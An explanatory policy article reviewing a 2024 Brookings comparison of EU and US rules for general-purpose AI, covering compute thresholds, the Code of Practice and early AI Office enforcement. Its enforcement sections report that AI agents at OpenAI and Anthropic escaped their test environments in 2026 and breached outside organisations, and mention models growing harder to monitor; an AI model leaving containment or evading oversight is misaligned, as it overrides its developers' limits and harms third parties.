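# Larsen and Küspert's Brookings comparison of EU and US rules for general-purpose AI

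## The article and the two approaches it compared

*Regulating general-purpose AI* is a short policy article published in spring 2024 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In it, Benjamin Cedric Larsen and Sabrina Küspert compare how the European Union and the United States set out to govern the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. For the EU, they examine the AI Act, a law that imposes duties on the companies that build such models. For the US, they examine Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Act has since come into force, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

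Larsen and Küspert report that the European Parliament had approved the Act and that its formal adoption was still to come. This places the article between the Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024 and the approval on 21 May 2024 by the Council, where the national governments vote.

Larsen led projects on AI and machine learning for the World Economic Forum, according to the Brookings author page, and worked from the Forum's technology centre in San Francisco. Küspert was a policy officer in the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. She had already worked on the governance of general-purpose AI, according to her profile at the Mercator Kolleg, a German fellowship programme, after periods at the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and Boston Consulting Group. She had also co-written a 2023 report on the risks of these models, which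 *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* cites for the worry that a few rich companies are driving the technology and gaining power as they do.

Küspert's job matters when reading the comparison. The article's disclosures state that the Commission may review what its staff publish for accuracy and sensitive information, that the views are the authors' own, and that neither author took money from anyone with an interest in the article. Still, the AI Office is central to the EU half of the article. EUbusiness says it has more than 140 staff and directly enforces the rules for general-purpose models. An insider is well placed to get the Act's details right, and nothing suggests that the Commission changed the text. If the job influenced the article, it probably affected which weaknesses are covered. Larsen and Küspert call the ease of revoking the US order a "key vulnerability",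 but they never discuss whether EU legislators might amend or delay the Act. Their one warning specific to the EU is that the AI Office needs expertise and resources.

### Models, regulations and executive orders

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is, in the AI Act's terms, a model that can competently do many different tasks and that developers can build into many applications. Larsen and Küspert call such models building blocks. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, a model used in ChatGPT, which is a system, and in many other companies' products. The distinction matters legally because most of the Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose, so software for sorting job applicants faces different rules from a spam filter. A model that can write code, summarise contracts and tutor children has no single purpose. The GPAI chapter is the only part of the Act that regulates models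 rather than systems, as CFG, a Brussels think tank, points out.

An EU regulation is a law that applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas a directive takes effect only once each country has written it into national law. The Commission proposes a regulation, and the Parliament and the Council must both agree on the text. Changing it later normally means repeating this procedure, which is slow. The Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A regulation can also apply to companies based outside the EU. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, tell American readers that the Act applies to US companies that want to operate in the EU market.

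A US executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal government, issued without a vote in Congress. The president can use only those powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already grants, and a later president can cancel the order with another one. Two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Pouget (2023) wrote in *Biden's AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* that the order had to work within the government's existing authorities, which limited the restrictions it could impose, and that new legislation from Congress remained "crucial". The few duties that the order placed on companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry in the interest of national security.

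Other comparisons from the same months also start from this difference. Bloomberg Government's *EU and US AI Regulatory Push Overlaps Across Global Business* contrasts the US order, which relies on individual agencies for enforcement, with the EU law, which provides for supervisors and fines. A blog post from the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, attributes the American choice to habit, since the United States has no general federal privacy law either.

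When Larsen and Küspert were writing, the Act was not yet law and federal agencies were still carrying out the order. EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and representatives of all 27 member states had endorsed it in February 2024. Larsen and Küspert expected it to be published between May and July, with the GPAI rules applying 12 months later. The order was about six months old. Most of its deadlines for agencies ran from 90 to 365 days, and the agencies had met many of the early ones.

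### The argument, from Brussels to Washington

Larsen and Küspert start with how EU lawmakers changed course. The Commission's 2021 draft treated AI mainly as a product with an intended purpose. The Council in 2022 and the Parliament in 2023 widened the text to cover general-purpose models. Larsen and Küspert credit this to growing awareness of the models' possible benefits (drug discovery, personalised teaching) and harms (serious accidents, bias at scale, cybercrime). They also give an economic reason. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, had the resources to build the most influential models, and small European firms that built on those models complained of depending on them. Civil society groups wanted the duties suited to the original developers to fall on those developers rather than on smaller firms downstream.

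Pouget's account from November 2023 describes more conflict. The rules for these models were then among the last controversies holding up the Act. Some member states feared for their own start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and saw the calls for strict rules as an attempt by dominant US companies to protect their lead. They also doubted that the US government would ever restrain its own industry. Larsen and Küspert mention both start-ups only as challengers to the big developers and leave out the dispute. Pouget also explains that the US order mattered in Brussels because it showed hesitant governments that the EU would not be acting alone and gave negotiators definitions they could borrow.

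The resulting Act has two tiers of duties. Every provider must document its GPAI model and give information to the firms that build on it. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable or most widely used models could cause. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional testing and security duties. Larsen and Küspert describe an AI Office that can demand information, order evaluations, request corrections and impose fines. A scientific panel of independent experts supports it, and companies, researchers and civil society help work out the details of the rules in codes of practice.

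On the American side the starting point is what they call a laissez-faire approach, with each agency making its own policy. They then trace a run of steps towards the order:

- In October 2022 the White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".
- In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed voluntary safety commitments. Eight more followed in September.
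- Also in September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license developers of general-purpose models.

The senators' framework did not become law, but Biden's order took effect. It combined the earlier White House efforts in one document, covering topics from safety standards to privacy, civil rights and workers. The order used its own term, "dual-use foundation model", for a large, broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Developers of such models had to report to the government on their training runs and security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidelines for testing the models, and a new AI Safety Institute within NIST would work with industry.

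### Where the two approaches met and parted

The table shows the comparison Larsen and Küspert made in spring 2024. Training compute, in the third row, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding law | Instruction to federal agencies, with some binding duties for companies under the Defense Production Act |
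| Who is bound | Any provider of a GPAI model operating in the EU | Federal agencies; companies only for reporting |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, with other criteria available | 10^26 FLOP, until the Commerce Department sets its own conditions |
| Risks in view | Systemic risks, including major accidents, discrimination at scale and harm to human rights | Dual-use risks to security, the economy and public health |
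| Main duties | All providers: documentation, a summary of training content, respect for copyright. With systemic risk: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Reports on training, security, model weights, test results and large computing clusters |
| Supervisor | The AI Office | No single one; the Commerce Department, NIST and a White House AI Council share the work |
| Durability | Lasting governance structure | Open to change or revocation by any president |

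Larsen and Küspert find that the EU and US converge in how they identify which models to regulate. Both used training compute as a first test, though the US threshold was ten times higher and no model was then known to cross it. They also call the two frameworks "aligned" on documentation, model evaluation and cybersecurity.

That word overstates the similarity, because the two texts covered the same topics but had different requirements. The Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to run evaluations and secure the model, while the order required a company to tell the government how it was protecting its model and what it had found in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A developer with poor security could comply with the order by reporting that accurately. Larsen and Küspert's own observation a few paragraphs earlier supports this objection.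 They note that the order put no regulation on private companies apart from reporting.

The differences Larsen and Küspert list are easier to accept. The first is binding force, which largely explains the difference in permanence, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but legislators must act to undo a statute. Separately, the two approaches differ in the range of risks they cover. Biden's order treated large models mainly as possible weapons or security threats, while the Act's idea of systemic risk also includes discrimination and harm to human rights. The order discussed civil rights at some length, but it did not tie those passages to general-purpose models. Larsen and Küspert acknowledge this, so the contrast applies to the rules on these models and not to the two governments' AI policies as a whole.

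Larsen and Küspert compared an EU law with a US order, which was the only way to compare what the two governments were actually doing. An act of Congress would have been a fairer match for the AI Act, but there was none, and they say in their introduction that no federal legislative process dedicated to these models was under way. One could still object that the comparison was lopsided, since Pouget had already warned that the order, not being legislation, "is not the U.S. version of the AI Act". Much of the divergence Larsen and Küspert found comes from the kind of instrument each side used, so it is weak evidence of how worried each government was.

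Larsen and Küspert end with the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published in October 2023. They thought it suited both sides because the Americans were used to industry governing itself and the EU's AI Office had a mandate to work internationally. They hoped it would become a first shared reference for good practice, but they did not expect it to change much in industry unless it gained an enforcement mechanism, either in the code itself or through a credible link to coming regulation. In a footnote, they mention a more modest form of cooperation, an agreement between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute to exchange scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technical trends.

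### What Larsen and Küspert expected

The article contains six expectations that later events can test. Larsen and Küspert qualify most of them with "could" or "may" and state only the third as fact.

- **Revocation.** A future president could easily revoke or alter the order, "with the stroke of a pen". They connect this risk to elections.
- **A roadmap for legislation.** The order could in some ways guide future laws on AI safety. They had states and cities in mind as well as Congress. The US Chamber of Commerce had warned state leaders about a patchwork of local AI rules, and Larsen and Küspert suggested that states could avoid one by taking their direction from the order.
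- **Lasting EU rules.** The AI Act puts binding rules into a lasting governance structure.
- **Details by early 2025.** They expected the GPAI rules to be worked out in detail by then.
- **A shortage of expertise.** Both governments might miss their own deadlines for lack of people who understood the technology, despite recent recruiting.
- **A Brussels effect.** International companies might bring some of their practices into line with the Act to keep their access to the European market, much as happened with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. How far this would go, they thought, it was too early to tell. They expected the order's influence abroad to be indirect, at least in the short term.

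## Which models are covered: compute thresholds and their limits

The compute thresholds that Larsen and Küspert compare are very large numbers. Working out where a real model falls makes them easier to judge.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text and then adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. For every token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly

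C ≈ 6ND

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the US threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the US threshold.

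Larsen and Küspert write that both frameworks rest on "model size", which is loose. Size usually means the number of parameters, and the thresholds measure compute. A model with 70 billion parameters is below the EU line after 15 trillion tokens and crosses it at about 24 trillion, without getting any bigger. The phrase has some basis, since the US definition of a dual-use foundation model also required at least tens of billions of parameters. But elsewhere in the article they correctly describe both thresholds as amounts of computing power. (Plain-text copies of the article lose the superscripts, so the thresholds appear there as "1025" and "1026".)

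### What each threshold did

The EU's legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider may argue that the model is not among the most capable. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, they end when it tells the provider.

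The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

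The American test was simpler. Under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the gap, but the likely reason is that a specialised biology model can be dangerous even if it is far smaller than a chatbot.

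Both figures were provisional and applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, so the government would have known about the machines as well as the models. Such a cluster would need about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

### Systemic risk and dual-use risk

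The EU and the US both used compute thresholds, but they had different ideas of danger. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model also included models that someone could easily modify to make dangerous. The Federal Register text gives three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse could still meet the definition.

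Because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes discrimination and risks to fundamental rights, a model's reach can matter as much as its ability. If thousands of European companies screened job applicants with a model of ordinary ability that consistently marked down older applicants, the Commission could consider designating it because of its reach, though the American definition would not have covered it.

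A compute threshold suits the US idea of risk better than the EU's. Whether a model can help build a weapon depends on its capabilities, and Larsen and Küspert note that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Discrimination at scale depends heavily on who uses a model and for what, and training compute doesn't measure either. The EU therefore needed its additional criteria more than the US did. Larsen and Küspert mention the EU's "flexibility for other criteria" only in passing, but those criteria matter more than compute for assessing broader systemic risks such as discrimination.

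### Had any model crossed the US line?

Larsen and Küspert thought that a few providers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, might already have models above the EU threshold in spring 2024. Later evidence supports their view that no known model had reached the US threshold of 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, released a few months later, was still well short of it. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who said Anthropic told him in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model either. That model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Anthropic expected its future models to be much bigger.

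On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published an account of its own progress, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic staff later clarified that the figure includes the training done after the first, text-predicting stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

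Vladimir Nesov, one of the outsiders, revised his estimate in the same thread. He had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses that the company used about half as much hardware and a more precise number format, in which the chips perform about half as many operations per second. Together these changes lower his estimate to about 0.75 × 10^26. Such guesses depend on prices and assumed chip efficiency, and an error of a factor of four is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the American threshold.

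"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and he expects about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. The statement in the Brookings article was therefore very probably right when it appeared, but it would be unsafe to repeat now.

Kaplan's disclosure implies that most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been too small to trigger a report under Biden's order, had it still been in force with its provisional threshold. The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold, but it would first have needed to know that it was too high, and public estimates suggested otherwise. The EU's lower threshold leaves more room for such errors, because a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations is still well above it.

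### Why start with compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know early how much compute a model will use. Developers must plan training and allocate computing resources in advance, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles). A provider should therefore know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and according to the recitals, some may become clear only once the model is on the market.

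Compute is also easy to measure. A company that trains a small model only has to do the multiplication above, whereas a serious evaluation of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and time. As a first filter, compute can spare hundreds of developers an evaluation that few of them need. Article 51 uses it in roughly this way, since developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

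The first argument against a compute threshold is algorithmic progress. When researchers find better training methods, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to such progress, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

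backslashN and Nesov disagree about how much this damages compute rules. backslashN thinks this is very bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. By that reasoning, a threshold remains useful as long as someone keeps lowering it, which seems right for at least the next few years. To lower it, though, regulators would depend on information about efficiency that Anthropic kept private until December 2026.

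A second objection concerns the training that follows pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index Anthropic compiles from various capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The test settings varied between models, so small gaps mean little, but settings alone are unlikely to explain the twelve-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

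These figures are a stronger objection to a rule based on pretraining alone than to the EU's rule. The recital that Mishcon de Reya prints alongside the annex includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning before release belongs in that total, so a provider who enters only the pretraining tokens into 6ND will get a figure that is too low. After release, however, a developer can get better results without adding training compute by letting the model work longer on each question or giving it better tools. The automatic presumption would not cover such a model, though the Commission could still act on it because the designation criteria mention tools and autonomy.

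Replacing compute with another single number might not help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan responded that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine assessments of what the finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how large a part AI plays in developing its successors. These assessments would describe the danger much better than a single number, but they would cost much more to carry out.

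### How the tests changed

The EU kept its use of compute thresholds and added one to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The Act had defined a GPAI model by its generality, without a compute threshold, which left developers of mid-sized models unsure whether they were covered. On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the Commission's FAQ, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

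The Commission chose 10^23 as typical of a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, such a model reaches this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The figure is unrelated to the American one for biology models. A model above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify, as one that only transcribes speech might be, and one below it may qualify if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

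The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, but only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean further training on more than about 5.2 trillion tokens, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the rule in fixed amounts, a third of 10^23 FLOP for GPAI models in general and a third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. Under the guidelines, these amounts apply only when a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute.

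The one-third rule protects small businesses, as intended, but it has the same weakness as the main threshold. A company could use a modest amount of fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill without becoming responsible for the model as a provider.

The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, found that the Commission had changed its position on several points and expected further changes as the technology develops. The Commission's FAQ still gave the same figures in April 2026.

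The 10^25 presumption also remains unchanged in the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated as at 27 July 2026 to include a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that rival the most advanced models. If the aim is to cover only such models, the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise the threshold. Keeping the number unchanged avoids that choice and leaves individual providers to argue that a model above the threshold has fallen behind the frontier.

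The federal test stopped using compute when Biden's order ended. Some state laws use the 10^26 figure, but Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 contains no compute threshold. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instead gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the test.

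This addresses the objection about algorithmic progress, because a model that is good at breaking into computers can qualify however little compute went into it. But outsiders cannot check where the cutoff is, and a developer cannot calculate in advance whether a planned model will cross it. The test is also much narrower than Biden's definition, which listed biological weapons and the evasion of human control alongside cyberattacks. Under the 2026 order, a model that excelled at either of the first two but not at hacking would have no evident way to be designated.

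## The EU's binding rules: from text to enforcement

The EU's duties for providers of GPAI models did not yet apply when Larsen and Küspert described them. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to penalize those that do not. The first enforcement cases may depend on an exemption that the Brookings article covers in one sentence.

### Two tiers of duties

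Every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model and show it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model

The Brookings article says that providers must draw up documentation "or" provide training summaries. The Act requires both.

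The open-source exemption removes the first two of the four duties. The reason, according to Larsen and Küspert, is that open-source developers already disclose a great deal. This reasoning holds for documentation, since anyone can inspect a published model. It holds less well for training data, which developers often keep secret even when they release the model openly, so it makes sense that they still have to publish a summary of it.

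Providers of models with systemic risk (those above the 10^25 threshold or designated by the Commission) have further duties, and open-source providers are not exempt. They must evaluate the model, including with red-team tests, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against attack. The certification firm Nemko notes that the security duty also covers physical infrastructure, such as data centres. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the Commission's list of systemic risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

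The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or how many days a provider has to report an incident. Those details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Larsen and Küspert had expected the details by early 2025. The delay left providers 23 days to study the Code before their duties began. Larsen and Küspert had worried that a shortage of expertise would cause delays, but the drafting procedure is a more likely cause of this one. Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment.

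The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to respect, among other things, websites' machine-readable instructions to keep crawlers away. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its model against that standard and reports the results to the AI Office. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, a commitment quoted in Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). A company that learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model has five days to report it.

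Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be following the substance of the three chapters in some other way. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as Google but must work out for itself how to show that it meets them.

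### Powers and timetable

The AI Office's powers run from mild to severe:

1. It can request documents and information, and interview company staff.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.
3. It can order corrective measures, such as new safeguards.
4. It can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
5. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

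The fixed and percentage limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the percentage sets the maximum, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

Larsen and Küspert list all of these powers except the fourth, market restriction, which may be the strongest. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also considers it one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider can reply that it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. Developers replace their models so often that this could become a routine defence. Pandit would rather the AI Office required measures to prevent the next incident, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the problem.

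| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for GPAI models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models placed on the market before August 2025 |

The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and Larsen and Küspert's forecast that the GPAI rules would apply 12 months later was off by three weeks. They do not mention the two extra years to comply that older models get, including GPT-4, which they use as an example of a GPAI model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls this the "legacy clause".

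### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The first serious test of the "lasting governance structure" came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended Act was in force by late July 2026.

The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The postponed duties include assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office is still testing a template for this assessment. The omnibus made the Act stricter in one area by adding a ninth prohibited practice, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

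The duties for GPAI models did not change, nor did the dates for those duties and the enforcement powers. One likely reason is that this part of the Act was ready. The Commission justified the high-risk delay largely by the lack of finished technical standards, whereas GPAI providers already had a Code and had been under the duties for months.

Larsen and Küspert were right about the rules they were comparing, but lasting rules can still be changed. EU legislators took about eight months to postpone a central part of the Act by sixteen months, and they finished only days before it was due to apply. They could do the same to the GPAI chapter. That would be far harder than revoking an executive order, but evidently not very hard when the Parliament and the Council both want the change.

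### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information to GPAI providers. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported more than 30 recipients. The questions covered security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their additional duties. The Commission also demanded information about copyright compliance, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*,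 and it pressed providers that had not published their training summaries.

Recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the question about containment. During tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) at both companies left their test environments and breached outside organisations. The companies disclosed this in July and voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the AI Office's response on 14 October.

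In November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a press report that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of them and had not found that either company broke the law.

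Whether that is too slow depends on what one expects of a new regulator. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". But the Commission needs a solid factual record for a fine to survive in court, especially when the companies have a serious argument that the Act does not apply.

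### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

That argument depends on the research exemption. Larsen and Küspert wrote that the Act does not cover models used for research and development before release. This fairly summarizes Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

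Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Scannell thinks the legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, and that it is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply before a product reaches the market.

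The Commission has given two answers that are not quite consistent. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pretraining run. But an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, an American platform with customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

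The official's answer has the weaker basis in the text. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model is on the market, and the article does not mention accidental effects. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an escape is not planned.

The lifecycle answer is better, at least for models that a company later releases in the EU. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, and the Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, expressly covers development before release. The Commission could then ask whether the company had taken the risk of an escape seriously, without claiming to regulate the test itself. Bloomberg's sources seem to have something like this in mind. According to Stanciuc, they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment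 during internal research. For a model that the company only tests and never uses or releases, Scannell's reading looks right.

A middle case arises when a company uses a model internally without selling it. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that internal use brings the model under the Act unless the model serves only scientific research. Tests before internal use would remain exempt. This reading is also contested. Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal use, and Pistillo calls the matter an open question.

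The Commission already seems to believe that the Act covers some testing accidents. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May 2026 accident, in which its models got out of testing. The Act could not have required that report if it excluded everything that happens in a test.

Timing gives the companies another possible defence. The May accident and the breaches they disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine took effect. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish it retroactively. Failures that continued after 2 August would be easier to punish, so the November question about what the companies have changed is important.

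### Staff and expertise

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. If all 72 dealt with the 30 or so companies that received requests in August, there would be a little over two people per company. Touzet estimates that only about 35 people work on enforcement.

The AI Office may gain 38 staff, an increase of about a quarter. McNeil reported at the end of July that the office was expanding by this number and that the new staff would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, though, the posts were a Commission proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

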